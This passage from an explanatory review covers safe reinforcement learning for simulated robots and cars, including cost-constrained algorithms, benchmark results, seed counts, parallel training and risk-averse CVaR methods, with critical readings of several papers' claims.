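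A policy can also be much safer while giving up little reward. In one episode of *Goal* at level 1, unconstrained PPO cut straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while a policy trained with CRPO went around most of the hazards and reached 31. CRPO takes a step to reduce cost whenever the cost exceeds its limit, and a step to increase reward otherwise. On average, CRPO earned a reward of 33.2 with a cost of 24.8, which is about 9% less reward and 75% less cost than PPO's 36.6 and 100.4.

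Tomilin and colleagues also tested SAC, the other commonly used standard algorithm, on four level 1 tasks. It exceeded the cost limit on all four, including *Height*, where PPO had stayed within it. Adding a Lagrange multiplier brought SAC under the limit on every task. On *Height*, SAC with the multiplier earned 4,988, compared with 2,719 for PPO with a multiplier.

Final scores don't show whether a method exceeded the cost limit during training. On *Velocity*, every method examined met the limit at the end, but all except FOCOPS exceeded it earlier, and FOCOPS barely learned to move. Averaged over all of training, P3O's cost on *Velocity* was more than 25 above the limit. P3O also learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, so a method can look efficient because it allows more risk early in training.

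Tomilin and colleagues tried two other training schedules for the hardest levels: training on the three levels in order, and training PPO without constraints before switching to a safe method. Both helped on *Pathway*, where direct training had made the walker so cautious that it stayed below the cost limit, but not on *Goal*. On *Reach*, most policies that started unconstrained never got back under the limit.

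### Learning from camera images

In the main comparison, each policy received numbers such as the robot's joint positions and velocities, and policies for navigating robots also received readings from simulated distance sensors. Because real robots often have to rely on cameras, Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO and three safe methods on 64 × 64 pixel images, either from a camera on the robot or from an external one.

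No method, including PPO with no constraint, learned a useful policy from images on five of the eight tasks, which were the walking tasks and the arm. On the three navigation tasks, every method earned less reward from the robot's own camera than from the usual measurements, and even less from the outside camera. No method learned to push the block with the outside camera. Images also made the cost limit harder to meet.

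Unconstrained PPO also failed on the five hardest tasks, so safety was not the main obstacle there. The policies may have failed because each received a single frame, which does not show speed. A cart 8 m from an edge may be stationary or moving too fast to stop, and the frame could look the same in both cases. Tomilin and colleagues did not test whether a sequence of frames would help.

### How many training runs a comparison needs

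Two training runs with identical settings can produce very different policies, because the network's initial weights and the exploration noise are random. Researchers control this randomness with a number called a *seed* and repeat the training with several seeds. To find out how many seeds they needed, Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times on every level 1 task. They then measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a fraction of the average score.

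| Number of seeds | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With three seeds, an average score of 100 could therefore easily reflect a true average of 70 or 130. Using more than five seeds narrowed the interval only slightly on most tasks, and the main comparison used ten. Some tasks need more seeds than others, since the interval at ten seeds was about 5% on *Goal* and *Circle* but 30% on *Push*, *Lift* and *Pathway*.

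A narrow interval from a few runs can also be misleading. On *Reach* and *Push*, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. This is likely when training usually works but sometimes fails completely. If one run in five fails, three runs have a 51% chance of including no failures, and ten runs have an 11% chance. For a dangerous task, the occasional failed run may matter more than the average.

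Safety Gym's three runs per task are weak evidence about any single task. Its averages over 18 tasks are more reliable, and a drop in excess cost from 1.00 to 0.03 is too large to be due to chance.

### Training thousands of robots at once

Simulating thousands of robots at once makes these repetitions practical, but it makes cost harder to measure. Lim and Yoo (2026) studied this problem in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, using versions of Safety Gym's *Goal* task. The cost limit applies to a whole episode of 1,000 steps, but with 2,000 robots in parallel, the algorithm updates the policy after only ten steps from each.

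If all the robots start together, they finish an episode only once every 100 updates. Until the next episode ends, the algorithm has to reuse the last cost measurement, even though the policy keeps changing. Even a new measurement is out of date, because it includes costs that earlier versions of the policy incurred.

Their solution is to stagger the starts. They divide the 2,000 robots into 100 groups of 20, and the groups are at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 990 of their episodes. Each batch of ten steps then covers every part of an episode. Adding up the groups' average costs gives an estimate for a whole episode under the current policy:

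estimated cost = c₀ + c₁₀ + c₂₀ + … + c₉₉₀

where c₁₀, for example, is the average cost in the group that has just gone from step 10 to step 20. If each group averages 0.25, the estimate is 25.

The estimate still has two sources of error. It uses only 20 robots per group, and earlier policies determined where each robot started its ten steps. Lim and Yoo therefore add a safety margin for each error and require the total to stay below the limit. The table shows results for CPO with the Point robot, averaged over eight runs.

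| How the robots start | Robots | Safety margin | Reward | Cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| together | 2,000 | no | 15.1 | 55.5 |
| staggered | 2,000 | no | 14.6 | 27.1 |
| staggered | 2,000 | yes | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| staggered | 8,000 | no | 21.2 | 27.0 |
| staggered | 8,000 | yes | 18.8 | 21.2 |

Staggering halved the cost with almost no loss of reward, so most of the original violation came from bad measurement. The margin then brought the cost under the limit, but with 2,000 robots it also halved the reward. More robots make the estimate more precise, so the margin can shrink, and with 32,000 robots the smaller margin reduced the reward by less than 2%.

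Nearly all of the margin's benefit came from the part that accounts for the small number of robots. The correction for earlier policies had little effect on its own, and Lim and Yoo suggest testing it on tasks where a robot's position depends more on what previous policies did. For the same total number of steps, training with short segments generally ended with lower rewards than training with whole episodes, but with 8,000 robots it reached similar rewards in much less time.

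Tomilin and colleagues also used short segments, of eight steps, but had a simpler way to avoid waiting for episodes to finish. They divided the limit by the episode length and used this per-step limit to update the multiplier.

### Irreversible failure or a broken rule?

One way to tell a dangerous task from a task with a safety rule is to check whether a robot can still succeed if it makes one mistake and then behaves perfectly. A robot cannot correct an arrow that has missed, and a cart that has gone over the edge earns no more reward. In Safety Gym, by contrast, a robot that spends ten steps in a hazard and then avoids all hazards has a cost of 10, but it earns reward as before and counts as safe.

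By this test, most of CRAX consists of rules. The sphere can roll out of a hazard, and the arm can swing through one. Solid obstacles block movement but do not end the episode. In one level 3 episode of *Circle*, unconstrained PPO stayed outside the arena throughout. Its average cost on that task was 99.4 over 1,000 steps, which implies a cost of about 0.1 per step outside. At that rate, a cost limit of 25 would let the robot spend a quarter of every episode out of bounds.

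*Velocity* adds cost for speed even though there is nothing for the humanoid to hit. A speed limit can be a sensible precaution, since a faster robot needs more room to stop. Like the speed limit, the height and foot rules restrict how a robot moves without making any particular mistake fatal.

Falling is the main irreversible failure in CRAX. It ends the episode for robots that can lose their balance, but it adds to the cost only in *Pathway*. In *Velocity* and *Lift*, a robot that falls stops accumulating both reward and cost, so it can pass the safety test by falling early. This may have happened with FOCOPS on *Velocity* at level 1, where it had a reward of 228 and a cost of only 3.1, compared with a reward of 2,443 for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The published scores cannot confirm this because they do not distinguish a robot that fell from one that stood still or walked slowly.

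*Pathway* is the most similar to the stepping-stone courses, but its hazards are zones drawn on solid ground. A foot that lands in one can lift off again, and the cost is smaller if the foot only touches the edge. Unconstrained PPO stayed within the limit on the first two levels, so the only task whose cost includes a real failure was also one of the easiest to pass without a safety method.

Lim and Yoo's other task is a better example of how a cost can help prevent a fall. A simulated four-legged robot, Laikago, incurs cost when it tilts more than 15° or its centre of mass drops below 0.35 m. A robot tilted 16° can usually recover, so these costs give warning before an irreversible fall. Massiani and colleagues recommended penalising failure early for a similar reason.

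The simpler tasks can reasonably be defended because their hazards and vases can represent harm that a simulator doesn't need to model in detail. For example, a robot that hits a person may be able to continue undamaged, even though the harm is irreversible. But the limit on contact then has to reflect what the hazard represents. Twenty-five steps of contact per episode might be acceptable for a scuffed floor but would be absurd for a pedestrian.

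Ray and colleagues considered defining safety in terms of reversibility but rejected the idea because it would rule out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. For example, a robot could never cut a piece of wood to length. This is a sound objection to banning every irreversible action. A failure set avoids the problem because it contains only the outcomes the designer wants to prevent.

The main suites don't include tasks that combine real failure with a reward for approaching it, such as Luo and Ma's pendulum and cart-pole tasks or courses with real gaps. Billiards tests the precision of a single irreversible action. The existing suites could come closer to such tasks without new physics by ending an episode at the first contact and reporting how many episodes had none. CRAX lets the designer change the cost limit, but Tomilin and colleagues tried only 15, 25 and 35 with the Lagrangian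 method. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it, and a limit near zero would probably reduce reward further.

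## What do average scores hide, and does training on the worst outcomes help?

Standard training maximises a policy's average return, and the safety suites score it mainly by its average cost. Both averages can look good even when a few runs go very badly. Some researchers therefore train policies on their worst outcomes. In simulation this has reduced collisions and falls, but the most cautious policies sometimes stop doing the task.

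### When the higher average is the worse choice

Suppose policy A earns 100 in 99% of its runs and loses 1,000 in the other 1%, while policy B earns 85 every time. A's average is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, so an algorithm that maximises expected return picks A. Such an objective is *risk-neutral* because it depends only on the average outcome, not the spread of outcomes.

Now compare only the worst 5% of runs. B still earns 85. A fifth of A's worst runs are disasters and the rest earn 100, so their average is

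(0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.04 × 100) / 0.05 = −120

The average over a chosen worst fraction α is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). If q(u) is the return that a share u of runs fail to exceed, then

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible return. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the α percentile. The two definitions agree for smooth distributions but not for policy A. Its 5th percentile is 100, so every run's return is at or below that value, and the average is again 89.

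For policy A, the formula with the integral gives 100 − 1,100 × 0.01/α for any α of at least 1%. CVaR therefore counts the disaster as if it were 1/α times as frequent, or 20 times as frequent when α is 5%. B has the higher CVaR for every α below 73%, so it is the better choice even under mild risk aversion. But CVaR is still an average, so a rare enough disaster barely lowers it. If A's disaster happened only once in 10,000 runs, its CVaR over the worst 5% would be 97.8, which is higher than B's.

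### Two robots with the same average cost

A limit on average cost has the same fault, which *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls "expectation myopia". The earlier robot that spent one whole episode in 40 pressed against a person meets the usual limit of 25, and so does the one with 25 unsafe steps in every episode. CVaR, here the average of the highest costs, distinguishes the two. Over the worst 5% of episodes, the first robot averages a cost of 500 and the second averages 25.

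Which robot is safer depends on what the cost represents. The robot with 39 clean episodes in 40 is safer if any contact is a disaster, but the other is safer if only prolonged contact does damage. A replacement for the average therefore has to measure how often things go wrong, how badly, or both.

### Learning a distribution of returns

A standard critic predicts only the average return, but CVaR also depends on the spread of returns. One could estimate it by simulating many runs from each state, but doing this at every update would take too much computing. *Distributional reinforcement learning* instead trains the critic to predict a whole distribution Z of returns, using the relation

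Z(s, a) = r + γZ(s′, a′)

where both sides have the same distribution. Suppose an oncoming car is equally likely to yield, which leads to a return of 20, or to speed up and cause a collision worth −50. An ordinary critic learns the average, −15. A distributional critic can learn that the return varies widely.

Training updates the critic from experience and adjusts the policy's actions to raise the CVaR that the critic predicts. Tang and colleagues explain that both have to learn together because a distribution fitted first to an ordinary policy would describe the outcomes when that policy makes all the later decisions. Its predictions would be wrong if one then used them to pick the actions whose worst cases are least bad.

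Tang and colleagues treat each distribution as normal and describe it by its mean and standard deviation. CVaR is then the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and for the worst 5% that multiple is 2.06. Policy A has a mean of 89 and a standard deviation of about 109, so its estimated CVaR is −137, fairly close to the true −120. For the worst 1%, the estimate is −203, but the true value is −1,000. Tang and colleagues consider the approximation acceptable because the collision penalty limits how low the return can go.

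A more flexible critic predicts many quantiles of the return, so the distribution can have any shape. CVaR is then the average of the lowest quantiles.

### Cautious driving in faster traffic

Tang and colleagues built their method on DDPG. They gave the policy α as an extra input and drew a new α at random for each training episode, so one network could learn both cautious and bold driving. A user can choose between them after training.

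In the simulator, the policy controlled a car's acceleration while a fixed program steered. The car had to turn left across oncoming traffic or merge onto a highway, and other drivers might yield, ignore it or speed up. The reward was −50 for a collision, 0 for failing to finish, and 50e^(−n/50) + 10 for completing the left turn in n steps.

This reward can favour risky driving. A turn in 50 steps earns 28.4 and one in 100 steps earns 16.8, so the faster turn has the higher average reward even if it ends in a collision up to 15% of the time. Tang and colleagues first tried larger collision penalties, such as 1,000, but the policies often stopped attempting the manoeuvre.

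In traffic like that used for training, the baselines collided in at most 6% of runs. Tang and colleagues then tested them in traffic that was denser and up to 10 m/s faster, with 100 runs per policy. C51 and D4PG also learn distributions of returns but maximise the average.

| Policy | Left turn: collisions | Left turn: completed | Merge: collisions | Merge: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, α = 0.02 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
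| Risk-averse, α = 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 1% | 43% |
| Risk-averse, α = 0.6 | 2% | 98% | 2% | 76% |
| Risk-averse, α = 1.0 | 23% | 77% | 11% | 79% |
| DDPG | 19% | 81% | 4% | 96% |
| PPO | 40% | 60% | 33% | 67% |
| C51 | 11% | 89% | 5% | 95% |
| D4PG | 2% | 98% | 10% | 90% |

The cautious settings did not lower the completion rate for the left turn, but in merging, the most cautious policy avoided collisions by almost never merging. Tang and colleagues write that their method kept the success rate high, which is true only of the turn. On the merge, DDPG completed 96% of runs with 4% collisions, and many people would prefer that to 76% completion with 2% collisions.

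D4PG's low collision rate on the turn also suggests that learning a distribution can help even without risk aversion. 100 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of almost 3%.

The α values in the table are not percentages of worst cases. For a normal distribution, the standard multiplier is φ(z)/α, where φ is the normal density and z is the α quantile. Tang and colleagues print φ(α)/Φ(α) instead, where Φ is the cumulative probability. If their code follows that formula, α = 0.02 corresponds to the worst 51% of outcomes and α = 1.0 to the worst 84%. Their proof assumes that each action has only one possible next state, so it doesn't cover the random traffic in these experiments.

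Without retraining, the policies were still more cautious at lower α in CARLA, a separate driving simulator. Lowering α from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the collision rate from 42% to 0% in the left turn and from 24% to 2% in the merge. The car completed 83% of merges at α = 0.2 and 76% at α = 1.0, so caution did not reduce success in the merge.

### A four-legged robot that falls less

*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (Shi, Bai and colleagues, 2023) applied CVaR to the Aliengo, a four-legged robot that weighs about 21 kg and walked without cameras. The critic predicts 64 quantiles of the return, and PPO-style updates train the policy to raise the average of the worst half.

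Shi and colleagues also added rare penalties for warning signs, such as a steep tilt or an overloaded joint. At each step where the body was rolled sideways by more than 1 radian (57°), the robot had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100 points. The expected loss is 0.01 points per step, while matching the commanded speed earns up to 5. They intended the penalties to leave the average almost unchanged while making the worst outcomes much worse.

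In simulation, the robot carried a rolling ball or a moving robot arm while being pushed with 100 N of force. Shi and colleagues measured what share of the full episode the robot stayed up. In a separate test, it walked off a platform. The baselines were ordinary PPO, PPO trained with more varied physics, and RMA, which estimates hidden properties of the surroundings.

| Test | PPO | PPO, more varied physics | RMA | Risk-averse |
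|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time upright: ball, flat ground | 21% | 17% | 22% | 95% |
| Time upright: moving arm, flat ground | 25% | 25% | 24% | 44% |
| Time upright: moving arm, rough ground | 21% | 18% | 22% | 29% |
| Landings from 40 cm | 14% | 21% | 44% | 93% |
| Landings from 45 cm | 14% | 14% | 21% | 31% |

The gains are large on flat ground and from the lower platform, but smaller in the harder tests. Raising the platform another 5 cm cut the success rate by two-thirds. Time upright doesn't measure how well the robot followed its commands, and Shi and colleagues say they prioritized staying upright over following commands precisely. The real robot recovered from pushes and missed steps in demonstrations, but these don't establish a success rate.

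It is also unclear how much the rare penalties contributed, because the comparisons did not test them separately from CVaR. Their effect may have been small, since an average over the worst half can at most double the weight of a rare loss.

Later researchers applied similar ideas to costs. According to Chemingui and colleagues, WCSAC (2021) and QCPO (2022) estimate the distribution of costs or its quantiles. EVO (2025) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, very large events, to model the highest costs.

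### Aiming for no violations at all

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) sets the cost limit to zero, rather than a positive value, for tasks where any violation is a catastrophe. Costs cannot be negative, so an average cost of zero means that violations have probability zero.

A zero limit is hard to train for. CPO ignores reward until the policy meets the limit. Suppose a robot can reach its goal only over a bridge, and at first it often falls off. The quickest way to reduce falls is to stop approaching the bridge, so the robot may never learn to cross it safely. Wagner and colleagues prove that CPO can fail this way in an example with two decisions.

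SB-TRPO requires less of each update. It estimates the largest cost reduction possible without changing the policy too much, requires a fixed share of that reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. The share is 75% in the main experiments, so if the largest possible reduction in average cost is 4, SB-TRPO requires a reduction of 3.

In practice, the algorithm mixes the update that is best for reward with the one that is best for cost. If the reward update would raise the cost by 2 and the cost update would lower it by 4, the algorithm gives the cost update a weight of 5/6 so that the mix lowers the cost by 3 (2 × 1/6 − 4 × 5/6 = −3). Wagner and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version in finite problems, the policy approaches zero cost and the highest reward possible at zero cost, provided a zero-cost policy exists. The proof doesn't cover the neural-network version.

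They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, setting every cost limit to zero. The table shows selected results for the point robot on the harder *Goal* task. CUP is another constrained method.

| Method | Episodes with no violation | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 79% | 0.1 | 17 |
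| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 | 88 |
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 | 110 |

SB-TRPO earned about a third of CUP's reward but had far more clean episodes. CPO had even more, but its negative reward means it was not making useful progress.

The table also shows that similar average costs can hide different patterns of violations. SB-TRPO and TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier had almost the same average cost, and both would pass the usual limit of 25. But SB-TRPO had violations in 32% of episodes, with about 56 unsafe steps in each of those episodes, while TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier had violations in 21%, with about 81 unsafe steps in each.

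On the easier *Circle* task, the car trained with SB-TRPO had no violations in 99% of episodes and scored 7.5. TRPO with a multiplier scored 13, but only 81% of its episodes had no violations. On the remaining pushing and goal tasks, 66% to 79% of SB-TRPO's episodes had no violations. This is far short of the method's target of zero violations, and Wagner and colleagues advise adding further safeguards when a policy is in use.

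### Counting survival instead of total cost

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat each violation as a chance that the run ends. The robot keeps moving, but for the purpose of learning, the probability of continuing after a step with cost c is

e^(−λc)

where λ sets how harshly violations count. This number multiplies both the reward for the step and the weight of everything after it. With λ = 0.2, one step with a cost of 1 reduces them to 82%, and after ten such steps later rewards count for only 14%.

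The constraint requires the imagined run to survive to a randomly chosen time with at least a given probability. Adding a constant to the reward at each step strengthens the incentive to survive, because the policy receives the constant only while the imagined run continues.

Survival does not measure how severe the worst episodes are. Suppose two policies each have a cost of zero in 90% of episodes. In the remaining 10%, one has a cost of 50 and the other a cost of 1,000. With λ = 0.2, both survive about 90% of full episodes, but their average costs are 5 and 100. Milosevic and colleagues prove that survival can stay the same while expected cost grows without bound.

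They tested two algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. AS-SAC modifies SAC, and VT-MPO modifies MPO, which limits how far each update moves the policy. Both greatly reduced cost compared with unconstrained MPO while keeping competitive rewards, and VT-MPO had the best overall balance of reward and cost. AS-SAC could achieve higher rewards, but its results varied more between training runs.

On *Goal* with the point robot, neither algorithm met the cost limit after a million steps. After three million, AS-SAC earned a reward of 18.1 with an average cost of 23.3, just under the limit of 25. The cost had a spread of 11.4, so some runs may well have exceeded the limit. When Milosevic and colleagues fixed λ on the car's *Button* task, AS-SAC either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward. They also note that their method discourages unsafe actions without prohibiting them.

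### Comparing costs with a safe reference

Chemingui and colleagues' SteinGate checks whether recent episode costs resemble an acceptable distribution. It divides each cost by the limit and caps the result at 1. The designer defines the acceptable distribution by specifying how many episodes should have no cost, how many may reach the limit, and how the costs in between should be spread.

Suppose the reference requires at least 30% of episodes to have no cost and at most 2% to be at the limit, while the current policy has 20% and 10%. The mismatch at the two ends is (0.30 − 0.20) + (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.18. Having more episodes with no cost or fewer at the limit than the reference adds nothing to the mismatch. For costs in between, SteinGate uses the *kernelized Stein discrepancy*, which compares a sample with a known distribution without first fitting a curve to the sample.

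A weighted sum of these mismatches plus the risk that the reference allows gives an upper bound on the policy's risk. While the bound is acceptable, SteinGate updates the policy for reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy only to lower the cost.

Chemingui and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with six seeds. The table covers two tasks with the point robot, and its rewards are averages over only the episodes that stayed within the cost limit of 25. Sauté and Simmer include the remaining cost budget in the policy's input.

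| Method | *Goal*: episodes within limit | *Goal*: reward | *Circle*: episodes within limit | *Circle*: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 26% | 19.2 | 78% | 47.2 |
| EVO | 99% | 3.7 | 99% | 44.3 |
| Sauté | 56% | 14.3 | 99% | 41.3 |
| Simmer | 86% | 12.3 | 92% | 40.8 |
| SteinGate | 99% | 9.8 | 99% | 46.2 |

SteinGate earned about half as much reward as CPO on *Goal* but only 2% less on *Circle*. It was as safe as EVO and earned more than twice as much reward on *Goal*. Chemingui and colleagues write that SteinGate consistently earned more than Sauté and Simmer. On *Goal*, however, it earned less than those methods, although they exceeded the limit much more often.

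SteinGate's test caps each episode's cost at the limit, so it controls how often episodes exceed the limit but not by how much. It treats an episode with 26 unsafe steps the same as one with 1,000. An episode with 24 unsafe steps counts as within the limit, so keeping 99% of episodes within the limit is a weaker result than keeping 99% free of unsafe steps.

### Too few disasters to learn from

Methods that focus on the worst outcomes have less data to learn from. If a batch of runs contains none of policy A's disasters, A's estimated CVaR is 100, so A looks better than B. Even when disasters occur, the worst 5% of 100 runs is only five runs. Chemingui and colleagues add that every policy update changes the distribution, so older runs become less relevant.

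One way to get a steadier estimate of the worst outcomes is to use more of the data. Shi and colleagues average over the worst half of the distribution, but this makes the estimate less sensitive to the rarest events. A critic can also learn from similar situations across many runs. SteinGate, which uses the costs of all recent episodes, kept costs under control with only eight samples per training round, although its results were noisier. However, a disaster that happens in 1% of episodes would be missing from 92% of eight-sample rounds.

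### When caution stops the task

A policy trained with enough weight on its worst outcomes may learn to do nothing, as the merging car did. A merge completed in 100 steps earned about 15, a collision −50 and waiting 0. Merging therefore has a higher average reward than waiting if the risk of collision is below 23%, but a higher CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes only if the risk is below about 1.2%. In heavy traffic, waiting is then the best choice under the CVaR objective, so more training would not make the car merge.

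A designer can choose a milder setting after training, but Tang and colleagues leave open how to choose it automatically. Shi and colleagues switch between two policies. The robot uses the risk-averse policy when the middle half of the predicted returns spans a wide range, and an ordinary policy otherwise. On a simulated course that mixed easy and difficult ground, switching gave higher returns than either policy alone in poor, typical and good runs. Switching works only if the critic detects danger early enough for the cautious policy to help.

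### Disasters the simulator never produces

None of these methods can learn from an event that is missing from the training data. If a simulated road is never icy, even the worst 1% of runs contain no information about skidding on ice.

Caution about known dangers can still help in new conditions. Tang and colleagues' cautious policies avoided collisions in traffic much faster than any they had trained in, although the danger, a collision with another car, was the same as in training. Shi and colleagues' penalties for steep tilts and overloaded joints could also make a robot less likely to approach a fall whose cause the simulator doesn't include. But the designer has to know the warning signs in advance, and some failures may not have any.

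The additional safeguards that Wagner and colleagues recommend could include a *shield*, a safety filter that stays active while the robot is in use. Shields typically need an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, so a danger missing from the simulator may also be missing from the shield's model.
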